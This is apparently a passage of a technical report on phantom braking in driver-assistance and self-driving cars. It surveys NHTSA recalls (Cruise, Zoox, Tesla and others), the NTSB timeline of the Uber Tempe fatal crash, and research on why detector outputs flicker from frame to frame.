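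Loss of sensor precision is a perception problem, and less precise measurements could well jump from frame to frame, but Cruise didn't report that they did. Misprediction is a prediction problem. A wrong response to a risk ahead could start with a false object or with a planner that overreacted to a real one. Cruise left the form's separate field for the cause blank and didn't attribute any crash to any of the three mechanisms. Its remedy doesn't help distinguish them either, because the updates changed perception, prediction and planning together.

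Cruise also disputed the basis for the recall in the first version of its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), stating that it did "not agree with NHTSA's conclusion" and was filing to resolve the investigation. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related, where NHTSA counted ten, and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. The documents don't include the data behind that comparison. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 20 August 2024, citing the recall and Cruise data that showed less hard braking after the updates.

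On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a test vehicle from Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, "braked unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist", as the company put it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between the lanes hit another Zoox from behind. Both vehicles had a safety driver on board, as did the Cruise cars in the first three collisions, but a safety driver can do little about braking that lasts a second or so.

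NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions and three injuries partly to hard braking by Zoox's software. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles and said the software might have "reacted over-cautiously" in some situations and "incorrectly anticipated a collision" in others. Claims Journal (2025) links one of the two issues to a bicyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

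By Zoox's account, the software erred in planning how hard to brake or in predicting where someone would go. The cyclist in Las Vegas was real, and Zoox didn't claim that the software had located them incorrectly. The case suggests that unneeded braking doesn't always start with a bad detection. Zoox had released the corrected software to all the affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, and NHTSA closed the inquiry on 31 March 2025.

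### The cases side by side

| Case | Best evidence for the cause | Kind of cause stated | Vehicles | Reports, crashes, injuries | Remedy and status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Full Self-Driving beta | Maker's filing; Tesla reproduced the fault | Output that changed over time | 11,728 | 39 reports; no known crashes or injuries | Recall; software update complete in November 2021 |
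| Mazda3 | Maker's filing | False detection, duration not given | 35,390 | No totals for reports or crashes; no injuries | Recall; reprogramming about 95% complete |
| Cruise | Maker's filing | Mixed: sensor precision, prediction, response to a perceived risk | 1,194 | 10 crashes (8 by Cruise's count); 4 injuries | Recall; software updates; inquiry closed August 2024 |
| Zoox | Maker's filing | Planning or prediction | 258 | 4 crashes; 3 injuries | Recall; software update; inquiry closed March 2025 |
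| Nissan Rogue | Maker's service bulletin | Steady misreading | 553,860 | 843 complaints; 14 alleged crashes; 5 injuries | Reprogramming without a recall; inquiry apparently open |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Complaints | None | Almost 3 million | 2,876 complaints; 47 alleged crashes; 93 injury incidents | No known recall; inquiry apparently open |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Complaints | None | 295,125 | 475 reports; 3 alleged crashes, 2 with injuries | No known recall; inquiry apparently open |

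The crash counts can't be used to rank the makers. Zoox had one crash for every 65 vehicles and Nissan one for every 40,000, but a robotaxi drives all day in city traffic and its operator has to report crashes, while a Rogue's owner may not report one. The Nissan and Honda numbers are also allegations, whereas NHTSA reviewed data in the Cruise and Zoox cases and concluded that the braking had contributed to the crashes.

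None of these cases is labeled "logs", the top label, because no investigator has published what the software reported just before the brakes came on. The exception in this report is the fatal crash in Tempe, where investigators did read the logs.

### How engineers trace a false braking event

Engineers with full access to a vehicle's data can usually find out much more about why it braked than these filings contain. They start with the logged object list, find the moment of the brake command, identify the object the planner was responding to, and follow it back through the frames to see whether it held steady or flickered. They check the video to see what was really on the road. They also compare the raw detections with the tracks, since a tracker can link detections of two different objects and calculate a speed that neither had.

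The log shows that an output was wrong but usually not why, so engineers run the recorded camera, radar or lidar data through the same version of the software again. If the false object comes back each time, the cause is how the software interprets that scene, and engineers can check whether a new version does better on the same recording.

If the false object doesn't reappear in a replay, the scene alone can't explain it, and the likely causes are timing, computing load or hardware. A simple replay could easily miss the fault behind Tesla's recall, because the same video would presumably have given normal velocities on a computer with a healthy link between its chips. To reproduce the fault, the engineers had to recreate the view of the road and also the state of the machine, in this case by waking a chip from sleep. A replay can also miss faults that occur when a car drops frames because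 of slow processing, since an office computer may have time to process all of them.

A third method tests whether a suspect detection caused the braking. Engineers delete the detection from the object list and rerun the later stages with everything else unchanged. If the brake command disappears, the car would not have braked without that detection. If the command remains, something else was enough to trigger it, perhaps a second false object or the raw obstacle points that some systems send straight to the planner.

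Deleting the object would stop the braking whether the cause was flicker or steady error, so telling them apart takes a variation of the test. Suppose a real van's reported distance jumps between 60 m and 52 m. The engineers keep the van in the data but hold it on its true, smooth path, then rerun the planner. If the hard braking goes away, the jumps caused it. If the car still brakes hard, the planner is overreacting to correct input, and steadier perception wouldn't have helped.

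These reruns are limited because a recording contains only what the sensors saw along the car's actual path. Once the altered software stops braking, the simulated car soon gets ahead of the real one, and the recorded images no longer match its position. The results are reliable for the first fraction of a second, which is often long enough to show whether a brake command appears. To study what happens later, engineers need a simulator that can generate new sensor data, and they must then check how realistic that data is. A learned planner that takes in images directly may also have no object list to edit.

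The deletion test also doesn't show that a detection was false. If Zoox's engineers had deleted the detection of the Las Vegas cyclist, the hard braking would probably have disappeared, even though the cyclist was there. Someone still has to check the video or another sensor to find out what was on the road.

Tests like these could have sorted Cruise's crashes by mechanism. Deleting the road user behind the car would show whether the software braked because of them, and correcting their measured position would show whether loss of sensor precision mattered. Cruise may have run such tests internally, but its filing lists only the three possibilities.

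### What an ordinary event recorder misses

Most private cars have an event data recorder, often called a black box, which investigators read after a crash, but it normally keeps no record of phantom braking that doesn't end in a crash. Under the US rule that covers most cars now on the road, the recorder has to save data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s. Even the hardest braking, at about 9 m/s², changes the speed by only about 5 km/h in that time.

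If another car hits the braking car from behind, the impact may trigger the recorder. It then typically keeps the last five seconds of speed, accelerator position and brake-pedal use, sampled twice a second. A rapid loss of speed with the brake pedal untouched suggests that the car braked by itself. But the rule doesn't require the recorder to store object lists, detection scores or images. The sampling would also be too slow to capture flicker, because a false object that lasts 0.3 s could appear and disappear between samples.

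Some cars store more about automatic braking in other modules. In its Honda inquiry, NHTSA asked for the stored braking events closest to each complaint, including the speed before and after, the duration, the maximum deceleration commanded and the system that commanded it. Honda supplied its answers confidentially. Such records can confirm that the emergency system braked and the driver didn't, which is much more than a complaint alone can establish. But investigators have to match each event to the right incident by date and mileage, and the data NHTSA listed didn't include what the radar or camera had detected. On that subject, the agency asked only a general question about how the system identifies and responds to "false target tracks".

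Someone has to collect all of this data before it is lost. The owner of the first Mazda3 kept driving the car, as owners normally do, and this erased the evidence.

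## What happened in Tempe when the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian?

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software repeatedly reclassified her and didn't predict that she would cross its path until it was too late to stop. The car failed to brake for a real person, which is the reverse of phantom braking, but the two problems are connected because Uber had built in a delay to prevent phantom braking, and that delay used up most of the time the car had left.

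This case is labeled "logs". Uber gave the recorded data and a playback of the sensor output to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators checked the car's speed and motion against Volvo's own recorders, which agreed, but had no second source for the object list. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a broken sensor probably didn't cause the crash.

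### The last 5.6 seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling in the right-hand through lane at just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline lists only changes, so each class and path applies until the next row.

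| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No response to her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Static | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car's | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane | No response to her; at 3.6 s, a plan to slow for a right turn ahead |
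| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her no longer possible; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
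| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

Early press accounts differ slightly because they relied on the NTSB's preliminary report. Fortune (2018), for example, reported that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact rather than 1.2, and that it first classified the pedestrian as an unknown object rather than a vehicle.

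At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the collision point and could have stopped in time with steady braking at 2.7 m/s², which is firm but routine for drivers. Based on the recorded speeds, the braking needed rose to about 4 m/s² at 2.6 seconds, 6.8 m/s² at 1.5 seconds and 8.4 m/s² at 1.2 seconds, when the software first treated the situation as an emergency.

### How a walking person became a static object

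Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the software had previously detected it, and from a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path from its goal alone. Objects in the class "other" had no goal. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software treated them as static and didn't count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software therefore alternated between two wrong predictions, neither of which required braking. It predicted either that Herzberg was standing still to the left of the car's lane or that she was travelling along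 the next lane like a vehicle.

A simple example shows the effect of losing the history. Suppose a person crosses the road at 1.5 m/s, and the software measures her position ten times a second with an error of up to 0.1 m. Over one second she moves 1.5 m, so the software can use the first and last positions to estimate her speed at between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s. If she is now 4 m from the car's path, she will reach it in roughly 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and the car can start to slow down.

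Then her class changes and the software drops her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed, so the software predicts that she will stay 4 m from the car's path. One frame later it has two positions, 0.15 m apart with an error of up to 0.2 m, so the calculated speed could be anything from 0.5 m/s backwards to 3.5 m/s forwards. The software needs a full second to regain its earlier accuracy, and any further change of class restarts the process. In Tempe, the class changed several times in the 1.1 seconds between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

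The car had the information it needed. It tracked Herzberg until the crash, and its radar estimated her speed when it first detected her. But when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software classified her as a new object whose speed it couldn't determine.

Changing classes don't explain the whole failure, though, and part of it looks like a steady error rather than flicker. According to the timeline, the software classified her as a bicycle throughout the period from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. By the end of that period it had a full second of positions to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave the goal more weight than her sideways movement.

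The software might have predicted Herzberg's path wrongly even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, because it didn't assign a goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their movement only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the wrong prediction to three faults: the software never identified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her, and it couldn't assign her the goal of jaywalking. The agency doesn't estimate how much of the delay each fault caused.

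Because the software predicted that Herzberg would stay still, it also made a bad steering plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make the plan impossible, and the timeline records no swerve.

### The one-second delay

Uber called its delay "action suppression". The system detected an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

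If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits on braking and jerk, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. The system would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

In Tempe the hold lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car lost only 2.7 mph in that second, apparently from slowing it had already begun for the right turn. When the hold ended, the collision was still unavoidable under Uber's limits, so the system sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The NTSB couldn't tell whether that slowdown began before the operator grabbed the wheel.

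Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away and needed about 27 m to stop, braking at 7 m/s². It couldn't have stopped in time, so the rule against braking only to reduce an impact would still have applied. The car would have sounded its alert and begun its gentle slowdown one second sooner.

Dropping that rule as well would have slowed the impact somewhat and improved Herzberg's chances of survival. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s², so the car would have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed falls to about 23 mph. These are simple estimates from the recorded speeds, but they are close to one in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set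 to Stop*, which quotes Dr. Humphreys's calculation that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed hard braking, or whether the braking was justified.

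Ride comfort may also have mattered. About a year before the crash, MyJoyOnline reported that Uber's cars had averaged 4.5 miles between "bad experiences", such as hard stops and jerky driving, in mid-January. Business Insider cites unnamed sources who said that managers pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a demonstration, so it couldn't respond to everything it detected. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive on a planned ride. The NTSB's findings don't include either motive, so these accounts depend on the employees and documents they cite.

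The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objects mainly to combining that delay with the rule against braking to reduce an impact. The commentary *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, however, calls a one-second delay "way too much".

The timing supports the harsher view. A car that recognises a hazard four seconds ahead has time to check it for one second. But Uber's delay applied only when avoiding a collision required emergency braking, which usually means that the hazard appeared suddenly or the software recognised it late. In Tempe, the software had already lost more than four seconds to unstable and wrong classifications. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, a measure against phantom braking delayed its response by another second.

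### The other causes

The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone had distracted her, rather than the software. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Uber's emergency design depended on an attentive operator, who would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time, according to the NTSB.

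The agency also found that Uber's weak safety management contributed to the crash. The company had no dedicated safety manager, rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras, and had moved from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It had also failed to plan for jaywalkers, even though its operators encountered them, its training covered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

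Green disputes this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that an operator inevitably loses vigilance after 72 routine trips on the same route, and that the NTSB should not have treated Uber as merely a contributor. His argument concerns responsibility and does not change the timeline of what the software did.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and AEB, a possible backup, whenever the car drove itself. According to KQED, the preliminary report said this was done "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons that are compatible with the first: the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module couldn't prioritise conflicting commands.

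Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its AEB avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulations left out the kind of error that affected Uber's system. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better evidence because it used a real XC90 and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

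### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which is one of several possible remedies for unstable classes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if that can only reduce the impact.
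- The jerk limit is 20 m/s³, four times the old one.
- Volvo's collision warning and AEB stay on, with Uber's radars moved to a different frequency.

Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

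After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence that the change would not bring back phantom braking at 45 mph on a variety of roads.

Uber also reran the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before that impact, which would have prevented the crash.

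The result is plausible, since gentle braking was enough at that distance. But Uber did the rerun itself, on an event its engineers already knew in detail, and the NTSB presents the outcome as Uber's account. The new software also included changes beyond those listed above. Because it classified Herzberg correctly so early, the rerun doesn't show whether keeping her history would have saved her if her classification had still been changing. Testing that would require rerunning the original software with only the history rule changed, and neither Uber nor the NTSB has published such a test.

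## Why do perception outputs change from frame to frame?

The simplest cause of flicker is a detector that scores each frame independently and reports an object only when its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a distant car that scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next disappears from the object list. The score changes because, in 0.1 s, the car's outline shifts slightly against the pixel grid, the background behind it changes, and the image sensor adds new random noise.

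How often an object drops out depends on how far its average score is from the threshold. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, a car that averages 0.53 falls below a threshold of 0.5 in about 16% of frames, or 1.6 times a second at ten frames a second. A car that averages 0.59 falls below it about once every 74 seconds. A shadow that averages 0.47 is falsely detected as an object in about 16% of frames. Real scores don't vary independently from one frame to the next, so misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, but flicker should still be worst for objects near the threshold. These are typically distant, dark or half-hidden objects, or false detections.

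Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used frame-to-frame inconsistency to find detectors' mistakes without human labels. They ran a tracker alongside three detectors and flagged every case where the tracker expected a car and the detector reported none. On a standard set of recorded drives, the flags had an average precision between 0.65 and 0.87 (on a scale from 0 to 1), so many of the flagged cases were real cars that the detector had missed. Adding a classifier to filter out the tracker's errors raised the scores to between 0.87 and 0.94.

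They also compared the left and right images of a stereo camera. Detectors often found a car in one image but not in the other, although the camera took both at the same moment. So a slightly different viewpoint is enough to change the output, even if nothing in the scene moves. The detectors are old, but Taherin and colleagues found the same kind of brief misses in 2026.

A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object exists. Faster R-CNN, one of the three detectors, gave high scores to so many false objects that Ramanagopal and colleagues set its threshold at 0.98, while 0.5 was enough for the other two.

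### Light, shade and obstruction

Changes in light can change a score much more than random noise does. Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and reduces contrast, and a camera leaving a tunnel may need several frames to adjust its exposure. Shadows can also come and go quickly at driving speed. If roadside trees are 10 m apart, a car travelling at 30 m/s crosses three shadows a second, and so does the vehicle ahead of it.

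Partial obstruction hides some of the evidence that a detector needs. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests occupancy networks, which divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict what, if anything, fills each one. In one example, the car drives past a pedestrian standing partly behind a tree. A network that used only the current frame missed the pedestrian in one of three consecutive frames because the tree hid too much of them from that angle.

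### Flashing lights and the PaniCar study

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of flicker caused by light. The team investigated why Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. Using the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, they filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds and turned on its red and blue emergency lights halfway through. They then ran four widely used detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame.

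With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell repeatedly, dropping below 0.4 in YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the same car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone showed similar swings.

There is good evidence that the lights caused the swings. A frequency analysis of the confidence scores showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, which was absent when the lights were off. A light sensor pointed at the same type of lights showed a peak at the same frequency.

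The effect depended on the lights and the surroundings:

- The researchers tried 14 flash patterns. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue ones, it scored the car below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.
- Darkness made the swings larger. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.
- Slower shutter speeds also widened the swings, while higher sensitivity settings narrowed them.
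- Frame rate made no difference. The researchers filmed at 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second, and the range of scores stayed the same.

The frame-rate result makes sense if the lights flashed 1.3 times a second. Each cycle then lasts about 0.77 s, long enough for about 18 frames at the lowest rate (24 frames a second) and 92 at the highest (120), so the camera captures both the bright and the dark moments at either rate. At the higher rate, each dip spans more frames. A tracker that tolerates three missed frames covers a gap of 0.125 s at 24 frames a second but only 0.025 s at 120.

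The researchers added three trackers to Faster R-CNN, but these didn't make up for the lost detections. Taherin and colleagues had more success, probably because their software filled short gaps with predicted boxes, whereas a tracker that only links detections can't fill the gap when the detector misses an object.

Feldman and colleagues also built a remedy called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame and passes the cleaned image to a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector still processes the original frame, and a final step combines both sets of detections. The table compares the original detectors with the retrained ones working on cleaned images, using YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

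| Detector | Average score | Gap between lowest and highest score | Detections above 0.5 | Detections above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.23 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

With YOLOv3, the remedy worked well at a confidence threshold of 0.5 but would make detection worse at 0.8, because it removed the highest scores as well as the lowest. It barely helped SSD. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised average confidence to 0.80, so removing the flare added almost nothing. Flare removal took 4 to 5 ms per frame on the graphics cards tested, while most existing methods took more than 40 ms. The published results cover only confidence in detected cars, not the number of false detections. That number matters for phantom braking because combining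 the output of two detectors can also combine their mistakes.

PaniCar shows a real car disappearing from the detector's output, so it is more relevant to missed vehicles than to phantom braking. It also doesn't establish what happened in the Tesla crashes. The researchers had Tesla's camera but not its detector, and they acknowledge that driver distraction was a primary cause. In many of the tests the car stood 5 m from a phone, and the distance test went no farther than 30 m, which a car at 30 m/s covers in one second. Still, NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights "under certain circumstances".

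### Distance from a single camera

A camera records the direction to an object but not its distance, so software that uses one camera has to infer distance from cues such as the object's apparent size. Small errors in the image can therefore cause large errors in the estimate.

The van from the first section is 60 m ahead and 2 m wide. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 1,000 × 2 / 60 = 33.3 pixels wide. If the detector draws its box one pixel too wide, the calculated distance is 1,000 × 2 / 34.3 = 58.3 m. The van appears to have moved 1.7 m closer, and if that happens in 0.1 s, the raw closing speed is 17 m/s. At 20 m, the same one-pixel error changes the distance by only 0.2 m. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is a bigger problem in highway driving, where the car has to react to things far away.

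A change of class can also change the van's estimated distance. If the software calculates distance from an assumed width of 2 m for vans and 1.8 m for cars, reclassifying the van as a car reduces the estimate from 60 m to 54 m.

Another cue to the van's distance is how far below the horizon its tyres touch the road in the image. With the camera 1.4 m above the road, this gap is about 23 pixels at 60 m. A bump that tips the car's nose up by 0.1° moves the tyres down the image by nearly 2 pixels, and unless the software corrects for the tilt, the calculated distance drops to about 56 m.

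Modern networks usually learn to estimate distance from many cues instead of using one of these formulas. They can be much more accurate than this arithmetic suggests, especially with several cameras or frames, but a distant van still occupies only a few dozen pixels.

### Sensors that disagree, and the dispute over radar

Radar measures distance and relative speed directly, so adding it should steady the estimates. But the software then has to combine two sets of measurements, which can itself cause flicker.

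Suppose the software treats a radar object and a camera object as the same vehicle if they are within 4 m of each other. The radar puts a van at 60 m and the camera puts it at 63 m, so the object list contains one van. In the next frame the camera estimate rises to 65 m, the match fails, and the list contains two objects. Switching between sensors can also change the list. If the software uses the radar whenever the camera's confidence is low, and glare keeps moving that confidence above and below the limit, an object that only the radar reports will appear and disappear. In Tempe, a handover from radar to lidar made Uber's software lose its estimate of Herzberg's speed.

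In a 2021 talk at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued that the company's radar did more harm than good, citing unneeded braking near overpasses. If radar misidentifies a bridge as an obstacle, as Nissan reported in its own cars, the software either ignores the radar, which defeats the purpose of having it, or sometimes brakes for bridges. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports a similar claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio.

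The argument for keeping radar is that it fails in different conditions from a camera. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* explains that radar can still measure distance and relative speed when sun, fog or water degrades the image, although it also produces stray reflections and must be carefully combined with the other sensors. Radar measurements can also conflict with a camera's false detection of a shadow as a car.

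Both arguments can be right. Removing radar should reduce false braking under bridges but may increase false braking at shadows. The net effect depends on how often each happens and how good the camera software is. A radar that measures height well could be worth keeping even if a weak one might not be. The Tesla argument is therefore stronger as a judgment about one car's sensors in 2021 than as a general rule that a second sensor makes perception worse.

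When ODI closed PE22-002, it remarked that some of Tesla's data coincided with the switch to cameras alone. This hasn't resolved the dispute, and two outlets drew opposite conclusions from the closure. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* lists the switch among the changes that coincided with the decline in incidents. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a vendor's blog post, calls it a likely contributing factor in the braking. The dates fit Basenor's reading better, because complaints began to rise after the switch and declined after the software updates of early 2022.

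The timing of the complaints alone can't show that removing radar caused them. The switch also made Tesla rely on new camera software to estimate distance and speed, and later updates, deliveries and publicity may have affected the complaints too. A better test would compare the rate of false slowdowns in cars with and without radar, on similar roads and in the same months. NHTSA published no such comparison, although its inquiry probably included both kinds of car, since it covered the whole 2021 model year and Tesla made the switch in the middle of that year.

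### Late and missing frames

The output can also change because the data arrives late. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m in 50 ms. If the software combines a radar measurement with a camera image that is 50 ms older, and treats them as simultaneous, their distances to a stationary object will differ by 1.5 m. On a bend, the delay causes a sideways error. A car turning at 10° per second rotates by half a degree in 50 ms, which shifts the apparent position of an object 60 m away by about half a metre, perhaps enough to make a parked car's edge appear to be in the lane.

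A constant delay produces a constant error, which engineers can measure and correct, but a varying delay causes flicker. Delay can vary because crowded scenes take longer to process. When the system drops a late frame, every object misses an update at once, even those the detector would have reported with a confidence of 0.99. The closest documented case is Tesla's October 2021 recall, in which a communication fault made neural networks run inconsistently.

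### What past frames steady, and what they leave

Many newer networks take in several past frames along with the current one. This helps most when an object is briefly hidden or badly lit, because the earlier frames contain evidence of it.

Using past frames doesn't remove flicker completely. Yu and colleagues also tested BEVDet4D-Occ, a network that uses earlier frames, on the scene with the pedestrian behind the tree. It produced an incomplete, unclear shape for the pedestrian, probably because it combined the frames too coarsely. Both the car and the people around it move between frames, so the network has to match parts of the old frame to parts of the new one. If it matches them incorrectly, old information can blur a moving object or leave traces of it where it used to be.

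Yu and colleagues built an add-on that selects relevant information from past frames and uses it to correct a network's output. It raised their measure of consistency for moving objects by 2.31 when added to a single-frame network and by 2.87 when added to ViewFormer. ViewFormer already used past frames, so its output must still have been somewhat unstable. The abstract claims that the add-on effectively eliminates flicker, but the higher scores don't show that none remains. The tests also evaluated predictions on recorded drives and didn't measure the effect on braking.

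Processing past frames also takes time. ViewFormer with the add-on took 0.12 s per frame, and OPUS-L, another network that uses past frames, took 0.16 s. At ten frames a second, both would miss the 0.1 s deadline on the hardware used in the test, so using past frames would remove one cause of flicker but add another. Faster hardware could solve this, but there would still be no past frames of an object that has just come into view.

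### Lost vehicles in fog, dust and glare

NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility is a possible source of documented cases of flicker on public roads. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, citing four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered areas of reduced visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency was reviewing six more incidents.

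In crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD didn't warn the driver in time that poor visibility had degraded its cameras, and it also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Losing track of a vehicle is a change in the output, but never detecting it is a steady false negative, and NHTSA doesn't specify which happened in each crash. It also doesn't mention FSD regaining any track it had lost, so these findings are evidence that FSD missed vehicles, but not that its detections flickered.

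In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for logs and annotated video of the crashes, which could show whether the tracks returned. It also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in missed objects.

Some of NHTSA's requests concern the radar dispute. The agency wants Tesla's tests from before and after the switch to cameras alone, along with detection distances and speed accuracy in clear air, fog, smoke and glare for the sensors Tesla has used since 2020. It also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document isn't public, and although its title sounds damning, Playtech points out that it could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario.

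Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The public may not see much of the reply. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

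## How does an unstable output reach the brakes?

A flickering object list affects a car's speed only if the later stages turn it into a brake command. Researchers describe that step with two simple rules, one for ACC and one for AEB.

### The two braking rules

*Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* (2010) gives the usual ACC formula:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

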